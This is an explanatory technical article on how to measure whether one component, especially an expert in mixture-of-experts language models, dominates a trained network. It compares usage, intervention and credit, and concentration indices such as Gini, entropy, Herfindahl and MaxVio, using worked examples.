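# Measuring whether one component dominates a trained neural network

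## What it means for one component to dominate a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, which are values that a training procedure adjusts using data. A component is any part of the network that researchers treat as one unit, from a part that produces a single number to a subnetwork with millions of parameters. A component dominates a network when it has most of the influence on something the network does. There are several reasonable ways to measure influence, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

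Dominance matters to engineers who want to shrink large models, which are expensive to store and run, because they need to know which parts they can delete. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to rank the parts by some score, delete the lowest, then retrain a little to recover lost ability. It also matters to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computations inside trained networks and want to know which parts produce a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys that field and examines whether such knowledge makes AI systems safer. A third reason to measure dominance comes from systems designed as a team of specialists. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a system handles mathematics with one set of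 parts and law with another, as is commonly expected, or whether a small core does most of the processing in every subject.

### Components and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, or list of numbers. A stack of layers updates the vector at every position, and a final step converts the result into a score for each possible next token.

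*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of this process that much later work relies on. Each layer computes a result from the current vector and adds it back, so at any depth the vector equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This sum is called the residual stream. It does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through it. A component is said to "read" from the stream when it takes the vector as input and to "write" to it when it adds its output.

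A standard layer has two stages. The attention stage consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each copying information from some token positions to others. Each head makes a separate contribution to the residual stream, which is a good reason to treat it as a unit. Textbooks usually describe stacking the heads' results into one long vector and multiplying it by a single matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products. The feed-forward stage, also called the MLP, works on each position separately. It is made of neurons, typically four for each dimension of the residual stream.

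Components' contributions add up in the stream, but their effects on the answer may not, because later components apply nonlinear functions to the sum. Doubling what a head writes may more than double its effect on the answer, or barely change it. Components can also cancel each other's contributions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear what earlier layers wrote by writing its negative.

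Some recent models compute the sum differently. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from DeepSeek, describes models that keep several parallel streams for each token. Before adding each layer's output, these models mix the streams using a matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1. The smaller model in the series, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has four streams and 43 layers, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026). A component's output is still one term in a sum, but the mixing steps in later layers reweight that term before it reaches the end of the network.

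Researchers partly choose which parts of a network to count as components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists attention heads and MLP blocks as the common units and notes that other studies use single neurons, or features that a separate program extracts from the activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components from features, defining a component as a place where computation happens and a feature as a hypothesis about a variable the model uses. Attention heads are there by design, but an experiment might show that the model doesn't use a proposed feature such as "this text is in French".

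### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the feed-forward stage with many parallel subnetworks, the experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. A small network, the router, makes the selection. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) sets out the steps. From the token's vector x the router computes one score per expert. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores (top-k selection) and runs only those. A softmax, which exponentiates the k scores and divides each by their total, then produces gate weights that sum to 1. The output of the layer is

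y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its gate weight. As in any other layer, y goes into the residual stream by addition, a step that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) writes out explicitly. An expert outside the top k contributes nothing on that token.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The two experts with the highest scores get gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Engmann and colleagues use a version of the formula in which the softmax runs over all the experts before the selection, so the same two experts get 0.64 and 0.24, which no longer sum to 1. In both versions, the size of an expert's contribution depends on the length of its output vector as well as its gate weight. If the second expert's output vector is four times as long as the first's,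 the second expert adds more to the stream despite its smaller weight.

Many designs add shared experts. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines these as experts that are always active, while the gating function applies only to the remaining, routed experts. The layer then adds the shared experts' outputs to the weighted sum above. According to Wang and colleagues, the shared experts are meant to hold common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialise.

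The numbers vary a good deal between models. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model that appears in many studies, has 64 experts in each layer, selects 8 and has no shared expert. DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects 6 of 64 routed experts and adds 2 shared ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, on any one token. The first few layers of the *DeepSeek-V4* models choose experts with a fixed function of the token's identity instead of learned scores, so how often an expert runs in those layers depends only on how common its tokens are.

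### Usage, intervention and credit

Three questions about a component are easy to confuse: how often it runs, what changes if someone alters it, and how much of the output should be attributed to it.

Usage is the easiest to measure. A researcher runs the model on some text, logs the router's selections, and computes each expert's usage frequency, the fraction of tokens on which the router selects it. Usage frequency is only informative for components that don't run on every token. Attention heads and shared experts run on every token, so they all have the same usage frequency.

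A usage count is an observation, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued for decades that observations and interventions answer different questions. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) arranges causal questions in a hierarchy of three levels. The lowest level is association, or seeing, which concerns how likely y is given that x was observed, written P(y | x). The middle level is intervention, or doing, which concerns how likely y is if someone sets x, written P(y | do(x)). The highest level is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had things gone differently.

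The barometer is a stock philosophical example of the difference between observing a variable and setting it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* recounts. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings storms. Someone who sees a low reading should therefore expect bad weather, so P(storm | low reading) is high. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't affect the weather, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is just the ordinary rate of storms. No amount of passive data can determine this second probability without assumptions about what causes what.

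The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention as overriding the equation that normally determines one variable while leaving all the other equations unchanged. Trained networks fit this definition unusually well because their equations are all in the code. A researcher can set one expert's output to zero, a simple form of ablation, and let every later layer recompute from the altered stream. Medical researchers have to approximate this by randomly assigning treatments across large groups of patients.

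In an MoE layer, the token is a common cause, like the air pressure. It determines which experts run and also affects the network's output through every other route in the model, so an expert that runs whenever the model does well may have little to do with the success. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, that evidence from one level of Pearl's hierarchy does not justify claims at the next. In their running example, a layer's activations accurately predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. This is equally compatible with the layer causing the refusal and with an earlier layer causing both the activations and the refusal. In the second case, editing the activations might not change the refusal. They ask researchers to name the exact quantity a method estimates before drawing conclusions from it.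 Engmann and colleagues apply the same reasoning to MoE models, where engineers use routing statistics to predict what deleting an expert would do.

A credit rule divides an output, say a score of 100, among the components, usually so that the shares add up to the whole. The effects of interventions need not add up this way. The encyclopedia's entry on causal models gives the standard example, in which Billy and Suzy throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. If either throw is cancelled, the window still breaks, so each throw has zero effect when tested alone. Most people would still split the credit for the broken window evenly, but they would rely on the symmetry between the throws, since the single-throw experiments showed no effect.

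### A definition of dominance

A component dominates a behaviour if it has more than half of the total score that a stated measure assigns to all components over a stated set of inputs. That is, mᵢ / Σ mⱼ > ½, where mᵢ is the score of component i. The cutoff of one half is a convention based on the ordinary meaning of "most", and it requires scores that are non-negative and can meaningfully be added. Summary numbers such as the Gini coefficient and entropy describe how uneven the scores are without using a cutoff.

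Each qualification in the definition can change whether a component counts as dominant. An attention head might dominate the copying of names from earlier in a text but be irrelevant to arithmetic. The inputs also matter. In their work on refusal, Joshi and colleagues observe that an intervention's success on the tested prompts does not show that it will work on new attempts to trick the model. The choice of measure matters too. Wang and colleagues describe a group of experts as dominating computation, based on the average weight that the router assigns to each expert. They call this average a contribution index, but its calculation does not include the experts' outputs. It therefore shows which experts the router weights most heavily, without establishing whether they also dominate the model's answers.

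Dominance also differs from necessity and sufficiency. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when that component works and the others do not. A gas grill needs both gas and a spark to light, so each is necessary, but it would be odd to say that either dominates. In the example of the two rocks, each throw is sufficient and neither dominates. A component can also dominate without being necessary, or without being sufficient. Suppose the components' contributions add up to a score of 100 points, and one component supplies a majority of 60. If the network answers correctly with any score above 30, removing that component leaves 40 points and a correct answer, so the component is not necessary. If a correct answer requires 70 points, the component is not sufficient.

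Ranking first is weaker still. Suppose one of 100 attention heads has 3% of the total influence and the other 99 share the rest equally, at just under 1% each. That head has about three times the influence of any other, but the other heads together have 97%. The top head would also rank first with a 90% share, so a claim of dominance needs the shares as well as the order.

### A four-module example

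A small invented network lets us compare the measures by hand. One of its layers has four modules, A, B, C and D. The network reads a sequence of 100 tokens, and the layer runs exactly one module on each token, as an MoE layer with k = 1 would. Module A runs on 70 tokens, B on 20, C on 9, and D only on the first token. Attention heads in later layers carry D's output from the first position to the rest of the sequence, so D can affect the answer long after it has run.

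At the end the network gives an answer, and a score records how strongly it favours the correct one:

answer score = 7a + 45d + 48·min(1, b + c)

Each letter is the strength of the module with that name, from 0 (silenced) to 1 (fully working). In the intact network, all four strengths are 1, and the score is 7 + 45 + 48 = 100.

The last term makes B and C backups for each other. For example, they might write the same information at different positions when later layers need only one copy. Either module at full strength adds all 48 points, and both together add no more, as with the two rocks and the window. Unlike the rocks, modules can also run at partial strength, so B and C at one half each would still add the full 48. The behaviour in this example is the answer score and the set of inputs is this single sequence, which leaves only the measure to choose.

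## Gini, entropy and other ways to summarise concentration

To measure concentration, a researcher first gives every component a score, such as how often it is used or how much the network's output changes when it is removed, and then summarises the scores in one number that describes how uneven they are. The same summary formulas apply whatever the scores measure. Most of them come from economics and ecology, where they describe incomes, market shares and the abundance of species.

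Summaries of concentration usually start from each component's share, pᵢ, which is its score divided by the total of all the components' scores. If an MoE layer selects eight experts per token, the experts' usage frequencies add up to 8, and dividing each by 8 gives the shares. In the four-module example, modules A, B, C and D have usage shares of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01.

### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

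The economist Max Lorenz introduced his curve in 1905 to show how wealth is distributed. For a network, the curve plots the running total of the components' shares, added from smallest to largest, against the fraction of components counted so far. Equal shares give a straight diagonal line, and unequal shares give a curve below it. The Gini coefficient, which the Italian statistician Corrado Gini published in 1912, is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve.

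In the example the running total is 0.01 after one module, 0.10 after two, 0.30 after three and 1 after all four. The area under this curve is 0.2275 and the area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the Gini coefficient is 2 × (0.5 − 0.2275) = 0.545. An equivalent formula avoids the geometry:

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) · pᵢ / n, with the n shares numbered from smallest to largest.

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to the number of tokens that each expert receives. For four modules, the multipliers are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the result is again (−0.03 − 0.09 + 0.20 + 2.10) / 4 = 0.545.

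The coefficient is 0 when all the shares are equal and 1 − 1/n when one of the n components has everything, so the highest possible value for four modules is 0.75. Some versions multiply the result by n/(n − 1) to make the maximum 1, which would turn 0.545 into 0.727. Very different lists can have the same Gini. It is 0.5 if half the components have nothing and the other half have equal shares, or if a quarter of the components split 75% of the total evenly and the rest split 25% evenly.

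### Effective numbers

Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how uncertain someone would be about which component processed a randomly chosen token. A component with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. The entropy is 0 when one component has the whole share and ln n when all n components have equal shares. In the example it is 0.834, or 1.20 bits with logarithms to base 2.

It's hard to tell from that figure alone whether usage is concentrated. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, addresses the same difficulty in ecology. A community of sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse as a community of eight, but their entropies are 4 bits and 3 bits. Jost therefore calculates how many equally common species would have the same entropy as the community under study. Ecologists call this the effective number of species, and economists call it the numbers equivalent. For entropy in natural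 logarithms, the effective number is the exponential of the entropy. In the example this is e^0.834 = 2.30, so by this measure usage is as concentrated as if 2.3 modules were used equally.

Converting entropy to an effective number of experts can change the impression a result gives. Bar Joseph and colleagues report usage entropies of about 5.0 to 5.5 bits in most layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 128 experts per layer. These values correspond to an effective number of about 32 to 45 experts (2^5 to 2^5.5), or 25–35% of the total. They describe the same values as 71–79% of the 7-bit maximum, which sounds as if about three quarters of the experts are in use.

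The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares, Σ pᵢ². It equals the probability that two random draws, made with replacement and weighted by share, land on the same component. Edward Simpson introduced it in 1949, and Orris Herfindahl arrived at it again in 1950. Competition authorities use it to judge whether a merger would make a market too concentrated. In the example it is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.0081 + 0.0001 = 0.538, and its inverse, 1.86, is another effective number.

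These effective numbers belong to one family, which Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, described as a continuum of measures that differ in how far they include or ignore rare species. The general formula is

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)),

where q, the order, sets how much weight the common components get. Order 0 counts every component with a non-zero share. As q approaches 1 the formula approaches the exponential of entropy, order 2 gives the inverse Herfindahl index, and as q grows without limit the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share. For the example these values are 4, 2.30, 1.86 and 1.43. A report of an "effective number of experts" therefore needs to state the order.

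The names also cause confusion. Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, train small networks with a penalty on uneven expert usage, which they call Gini impurity. Its formula is a Herfindahl index rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Elsewhere in machine learning, Gini impurity usually means 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is higher when the shares are more even. For the usage shares in the example, the Gini coefficient is 0.545, the usual Gini impurity is 0.462 and the rescaled Herfindahl index is 0.384.

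### What a high Gini leaves open

A component dominates if its share is more than half, so the largest share is the only one of these indices that shows directly whether one does. The table compares the indices on several invented layers of 64 components.

| Shares among 64 components | Gini | Exponential of entropy | Inverse Herfindahl | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One has everything | 0.984 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
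| Two have half each | 0.969 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Eight have an eighth each | 0.875 | 8 | 8 | 0.125 |
| One has 60%, the other 63 split the rest evenly | 0.584 | 10.3 | 2.76 | 0.60 |
| All are equal | 0 | 64 | 64 | 0.016 |

Splitting a 100% share equally between two components removes the dominance and doubles the effective numbers, but barely changes the Gini. The component with 60% does dominate, yet its layer has a much lower Gini than the layer with two equal halves, because the other 63 components have equal shares. Both effective numbers also rank the layer with two halves as more concentrated.

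A high enough Gini guarantees that one component dominates, and a low enough Gini rules it out. For n components, the upper threshold is 1 − 2/n, which is the Gini of the most unequal list without a dominant component (two shares of one half). The lower threshold is 1/2 − 1/n, because the most even list with a dominant component has one share just above one half and an even remainder, and its Gini is just above that value. With 64 components, the thresholds are 0.969 and 0.484, and a Gini between them is compatible with either case. With four modules, the upper threshold is 0.5, so the 0.545 in the example is enough to show that one module has most of the usage.

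The Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares, has thresholds that don't depend on the number of components. The index is at most the largest share, because each squared share is at most that share times the largest one, and the shares sum to one. So if the inverse of the index is below 2, some component has more than half of the total. If the inverse is 4 or more, none does, because a share above one half would by itself add more than a quarter to the index.

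The row with eight equal shares is an important benchmark for MoE models. Suppose a router always selects the same k of E experts and weights them equally. The Lorenz curve stays at zero until it reaches the selected experts, which are the last k/E of the list, and then rises in a straight line to 1. The triangle under it has area k/(2E), so the Gini is 1 − k/E. For 8 of 64 experts this is 0.875, even though the eight selected experts have equal shares. A Gini this high shows only that shares are unequal across all the experts. A small core of equals, like the one that Wang and colleagues looked for, can produce it, though many readers would take it as a sign of a single dominant expert.

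The benchmark is also the lowest Gini that the gate weights can have on any single token. At least E − k experts have a weight of zero on that token, and any inequality among the selected experts raises the Gini further. But the weights can be perfectly even when averaged over many tokens, if different tokens go to different experts. Averaging the per-token Ginis can therefore give a very different number from computing the Gini of the averaged weights.

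Veselý and Jitaru use a rescaled exponential of entropy to measure concentration in their networks, both for the weights on each input and for the average weights over the whole dataset. In some of their regression experiments, nearly all the weight on each input went to very few experts, while the average weights were close to uniform.

### Zeros, negative scores and small samples

Adding components that do nothing raises the Gini but leaves the other indices unchanged. If 60 idle components are added to the four in the example, the Gini rises from 0.545 to 0.972, while the effective numbers remain 2.30 and 1.86 and the largest share remains 0.70. Deleting experts that never run would lower a layer's Gini without changing what the network does. A published Gini is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether idle components were included.

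Idle components also explain much of the disagreement between the Gini and entropy. Bar Joseph and colleagues suggest that a layer can have a high Gini but moderate entropy when a few experts are overloaded and the others share the remainder evenly. In the table, however, the layer with a 60% component has a lower Gini (0.584) than the layer with ten equal components and 54 idle ones (0.844). Their entropy-based effective numbers are almost the same, at 10.3 and 10.

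Negative scores cause worse problems. They are common when a component's score is the drop in performance after removing it, since removal sometimes improves performance. Suppose four components have scores of 5, 3, −1 and −3, which total 4. The top two then have shares of 125% and 75%, so both have more than half. The Gini is 1.75, well outside its normal range, and the inverse Herfindahl index gives 0.36 effective components. The entropy is undefined because negative numbers have no real logarithm. If the total were closer to zero, the Gini would be even larger.

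Researchers can handle the negative scores in more than one way, and the choice can decide whether the top component counts as dominant. Taking absolute values gives it 5 of 12 points, or 42%, so it doesn't dominate. Setting the negative scores to zero gives it 5 of 8, or 63%, so it does. Absolute values count harm and help alike, which suits a question about how strongly components affect the output in either direction. Setting negative scores to zero suits a question about which component helps most. Reporting the positive and negative scores separately avoids the choice.

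Small samples make even usage look uneven. If a router sends each of 64 tokens to one of 64 experts uniformly at random, about 23 experts will receive none and the busiest will most likely receive four. The expected Gini is about 0.52 after those 64 tokens and still about 0.06 after 6,400, although the true value is 0. Small samples can also easily miss rare components altogether. In the four-module example, a random half of the 100 tokens would leave out module D's only token half the time.

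Bar Joseph and colleagues compared how models route Hebrew and English, using at least 100,000 tokens per language. They included two checks that other studies could copy. They tested whether the differences between the languages exceeded the normal variation between passages. They also split the text of a single language at random and compared the halves in the same way, which shows how large a difference can arise by chance.

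### How the choice of score can settle the verdict

Some scores, such as the gate weights on a single token, make a layer look concentrated by construction. Others make it look even by construction, including one in a study of moral content in OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 64 experts per layer.

In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether a few experts in OLMoE specialise in morality, using 1,024 probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a network's activations. Each probe learned to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones using the output of a single expert. In the layer with the highest average accuracy, every probe was right on at least 84% of the 96 test texts. The Gini of the accuracies was between 0.016 and 0.023 in every layer, and Reblitz-Richardson concluded that moral information is spread almost uniformly across the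 experts.

Those Gini values would have been low almost regardless of the result. A probe at chance is right half the time, so accuracies normally lie between 0.5 and 1. Within those limits the Gini can't exceed 0.172, which it reaches when about 41% of the experts are perfect and the rest are at chance. Reblitz-Richardson's guide to interpreting the coefficient describes strong specialisation as a Gini above 0.20, with moral features in two to five experts and the others near chance. But with 64 experts, two perfect ones and the rest at chance would give a Gini of only 0.029, and five would give 0.067. A single perfect expert would give 0.015, which is lower than the figure for any layer of the real model.

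The conclusion about evenness holds with a better score. Subtracting 0.5 from each accuracy leaves only the improvement over guessing, so one perfect expert among others that only guess would give a Gini of 0.984. With this correction, the published averages give about 0.03 to 0.06, which is still low. Even these values may largely reflect noise. With 96 test texts, chance alone would move a probe's accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points, and the standard deviation across experts in the best layer was 2.8 points. This comparison is approximate, because all the probes were tested on the same texts and their errors probably overlap.

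A low Gini of probe accuracy does not show which experts influence the model's output. Reblitz-Richardson bypassed the router and ran all 64 experts on the average vector for each text, so the scores include experts that the router might never have selected for that text. All the experts in a layer also received the same vector. If that vector already contains the moral information, a probe can score well on an expert's output simply because the expert preserved some of it.

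A probe may also find information that later layers don't use. Reblitz-Richardson cites a case from earlier work on a dense model, which has no separate experts. Training weakened a probe's signal for features of the model's persona by about three standard deviations, but ratings of the model's behaviour changed by no more than 0.01 out of 10.

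## How often a component is used: routing entropy and utilization

Usage is easy to measure in an MoE model, but the term can refer to several different quantities, and developers usually train these models to keep usage even across experts.

### Counts, weights and the busiest expert

Researchers use at least three scores to measure how much a router uses an expert. The selection share is the expert's fraction of the router's selections. The mean gate weight is the average weight the layer applies to the expert, counting zero for each token not routed to it. The mean router probability comes from a softmax over all the experts before selection, so it also includes tokens for which the expert just missed the top k. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, give formulas for the first and last scores, which they combine in a single training penalty.

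These measures can disagree even on one token. In the earlier layer with four experts, router scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2, the first expert has 73% of the gate weight and 64% of the router probability, but only 50% of the selections. If every token had these router scores, that expert would dominate by weight or probability but not by selections.

No expert can dominate by number of selections when the router selects k experts per token and k is 2 or more. Each expert runs at most once per token, so over T tokens it gets at most T of the kT selections, a share of 1/k. In OLMoE-1B-7B, which selects eight experts per token, the limit is 12.5%.

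Engineers often report a different number, the maximum load violation or MaxVio, which *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced. It compares the busiest expert with an equal share:

MaxVio = (largest load − average load) / average load,

where an expert's load is the number of tokens that select it. In the four-module example the average load is 25 tokens and module A has 70, so MaxVio is 1.8. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) gives the range, from 0 for perfect balance to E/k − 1 when the same k experts take every token. It also shows how to recover a more familiar quantity: the busiest expert runs on a fraction (MaxVio + 1) · k/E of the tokens. For module A this is 2.8 × 1/4, or 70%.

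MaxVio depends only on the busiest expert's load and the average load. In a layer that selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, MaxVio reaches its maximum of 7 if one expert runs on every token, even if the other 63 share the remaining selections equally.

MaxVio also depends heavily on how many tokens the researcher pools. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports results for a model that selects 6 of 256 experts for each token. With one balancing method, MaxVio was 0.74 when calculated from all the tokens in a training step (global) and 5.38 when calculated from the small batches on individual devices (local). By the formula above, the busiest expert ran on about 4% of tokens in the first case and 15% in the second, compared with 2.3% under perfect balance. Loads look less even in small batches because the text within each batch is similar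 and there is more random variation.

### The entropy of one token and the entropy of the average

Routing entropy has two common meanings. One is the entropy of the router's distribution for each token, averaged over tokens, which measures how widely the router spreads its weight on individual tokens. The other is the entropy of the average distribution, which measures how evenly the layer uses its experts overall.

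Current papers use the same name for two different entropy measures. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) averages the entropies of individual inputs, while *MoRE* (2026) computes the entropy of the total token counts. Both rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, so a reader could easily mistake the two results for comparable figures. A token's maximum entropy also depends on which experts the softmax covers. It is 3 bits if the softmax covers only the eight selected experts and 6 bits if it covers all 64.

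The difference between the two entropies is itself a useful quantity. Write pᵢ(x) for the router's weight on expert i for token x, and p̄ᵢ for the average of that weight over all tokens. Then

I = average over tokens of Σ pᵢ(x) · log(pᵢ(x) / p̄ᵢ)

is the mutual information between token and expert, the amount that knowing the token reduces uncertainty about which expert the router uses. Splitting the logarithm gives two terms. The first is minus the average token entropy. The second is −Σ p̄ᵢ log p̄ᵢ, the entropy of the average, because averaging pᵢ(x) over the tokens gives p̄ᵢ. So

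mutual information = entropy of the average − average token entropy.

Three invented routers with four experts show what each number picks up.

| Router | Average usage | Entropy of the average | Average token entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes all four experts evenly on every input | 25% each | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Sends each input to one expert, a quarter to each | 25% each | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
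| Sends every input to the same expert | 100% for one | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The first two routers have identical average usage, so they have the same Gini coefficient, MaxVio and entropy of the average, but their average token entropy differs. The second and third routers have the same average token entropy, even though one expert does everything in the third. This matters when training lowers token entropy to encourage specialised experts, as in *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026). Without some pressure towards even overall usage, the third router would satisfy that objective perfectly. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) proves a version of the same point using squared shares instead of Shannon entropy. It shows that if overall usage is balanced, a router that mixes evenly on every token carries no information about the input.

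Spreading work across more experts can reduce performance, but it doesn't always. Veselý and Jitaru trained small networks with fixed, equal weights on all the experts, and these did worse on all four tasks than networks whose routers learned the weights. On images of house numbers, a single learned router improved performance by about 20%. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, a change to the model raised the average effective number of experts per input from 1.88 to 3.25 with no significant change in accuracy.

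Mutual information can be high even when the experts' roles make no sense to a person. When a router sends each token to exactly one expert, the token entropy is 0 and the mutual information equals the usage entropy, which is 1.20 bits in the four-module example. Even a router that assigned each word in the vocabulary to an expert at random would score highly. Researchers interested in specialisation therefore often measure the information between the expert and a category, such as the subject or language of the text. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) tracked this quantity during training and found that it fell in every routed layer after the eighth pass through the data, while routing entropy rose. Someone who looked only at the entropy would have seen better balance and missed the weaker link between experts and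 categories.

### Training a model to use its experts evenly

Left alone, routers tend to favour a few experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes two costs: rarely used experts get too little training signal to improve, and heavily used ones become bottlenecks. The first cost can feed on itself, since an expert that doesn't improve gives the router no reason to select it. Noam Shazeer and colleagues reported this kind of collapse in 2017, in an early paper on sparse MoE layers, and added a penalty to prevent it. The Switch Transformer, a later design that sends each token to a single expert, popularised the standard form of the penalty:

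balancing loss = α · E · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ,

where fᵢ is the selection share of expert i, Pᵢ is its mean router probability, and α sets the strength. The selection share comes from counting, so it has no gradient for training to follow. The probability does have one, and the training procedure lowers it most for the experts with the largest shares.

If the probabilities match the selection shares, the sum in this loss becomes Σ fᵢ², the Herfindahl index, so training with the loss penalizes concentrated usage. For the usage shares in the four-module example, E times the index is 4 × 0.538 = 2.15, compared with 1 for equal usage.

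Too strong a penalty interferes with learning. When Bar Joseph and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B and a second model further on Hebrew and English, an α of 0.02 caused a sharp early rise in the training loss, while training went smoothly with 0.002. Chen and colleagues identify a related problem with small batches, which is that the penalty pushes the router to balance every batch when the aim is balance over the whole dataset. If a batch is mostly mathematics, for example, the penalty penalizes the router for sending it to experts in mathematics.

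A newer method adjusts the selection of experts instead of the loss. It adds a bias to each expert's score before the top-k step, lowering the bias of overloaded experts and raising the bias of underloaded ones. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* reports an average MaxVio of 0.04 with this method and 0.72 with the conventional penalty in a model with about a billion parameters, along with slightly better predictions. Several developers now combine the two approaches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) describe models that use biases for overall balance and keep a small penalty on imbalance within each text sequence. Chen and colleagues, however, call the conventional penalty the dominant approach and list OLMoE among the models trained with it.

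Training is largely responsible for the low concentration of usage in all these models. A MaxVio of 0.04 means the busiest expert gets 4% more than an equal share. This shows that the balancing method worked, but not that the experts matter equally, because the method would have equalised the counts even if they didn't.

Developers also have a hardware reason to balance usage. Large models spread their experts over many processors, and an overloaded processor delays the others. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this goal from model performance, which may be better when some experts are specialised and unevenly used. Yang (2025), in *Latent Prototype Routing*, shows that usage can change greatly with little effect on performance. In three small models with 128 experts per layer, replacing the routers cut the Gini coefficient of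 expert load from between 0.64 and 0.79 to about 0.05 and raised test loss by less than 2%.

Usage is more informative when it departs from the training target. The target applies to the average over the training data, so usage can still be uneven on particular inputs. In the final layers of the models Bar Joseph and colleagues studied, usage entropy dropped sharply for Hebrew but much less for English. After further training on data that was 60% Hebrew, Hebrew entropy rose across most layers and average scores on Hebrew tests improved. The extra Hebrew data could have caused both changes, so the result doesn't show that better balance improved the scores.

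Opposite imbalances can also cancel out when all tokens are counted together. *Relax Within, Balance Across* (2026) found this in models that process both images and text. Some experts handled too many image tokens and too few text tokens, while others did the reverse, so the layer looked balanced at the mixture used in training. When the proportion of image tokens changed, the layer became unbalanced, although the router had not changed.

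MaxVio, routing entropy and the Gini coefficient exclude shared experts, because the router doesn't select them. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, this leaves out the most frequently used experts in the layer. Eight experts run on each token, including both shared experts, so each shared expert accounts for 12.5% of the runs, compared with 1.2% for the average routed expert.

### Balanced use and specialisation

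Li, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing in Gradient Space* that balanced usage is not the same as specialisation. Specialisation concerns the joint distribution of experts and tasks, while balance concerns only how work is distributed among the experts overall. For example, a router that picks experts at random can be perfectly balanced even though its choices carry no information about the task.

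They tested this by training models on mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks, with eight experts and four selected per token. They measured specialisation by gradient-mass purity, the share of an expert's total gradient size that comes from the task that contributes most. The gradients indicate how each task would change the expert's parameters. They also measured utilization, which they define as the fraction of experts with at least half of an equal load, though the word usually means how often a single expert runs.

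Without any balancing, average utilization was 52% and average purity was 0.437. Two kinds of balancing loss raised utilization to 73% and 75%, but purity stayed at about 0.44 and accuracy fell slightly. Li and colleagues' method rewards the router for grouping training examples whose gradients point in similar directions. It raised purity to 0.565 and accuracy from 75.9% to 77.0%, but utilization reached only 62%. These averages come from two pretrained language models with their original parameters frozen, so they may not carry over to training a large model from scratch. Still, they show that usage can become much more even while the link between experts and tasks barely changes.

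In another experiment in the same paper, the router selected a single expert per input, which allows one expert to dominate by usage. Without balancing, the router concentrated almost entirely on one expert in 17 of 25 runs, and average accuracy was 80.4%. With the gradient method, this happened in only one run, and average accuracy was 81.5%, about one percentage point higher.

However, experts can specialise while their load stays balanced. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, argue that the standard balancing loss makes experts too similar, but they keep it and add two more terms. One encourages the selected experts to produce different outputs, and the other encourages the router to vary its weights between tokens. Overlap between experts fell by up to 45%, while MaxVio stayed close to that of the original method. In the table of invented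 routers above, the added terms move a model from the first row towards the second.

### The Standing Committee

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a very different pattern in models trained for balanced usage. They concluded that a small group of experts, which they named the Standing Committee, receives most of the routing weight whatever the subject.

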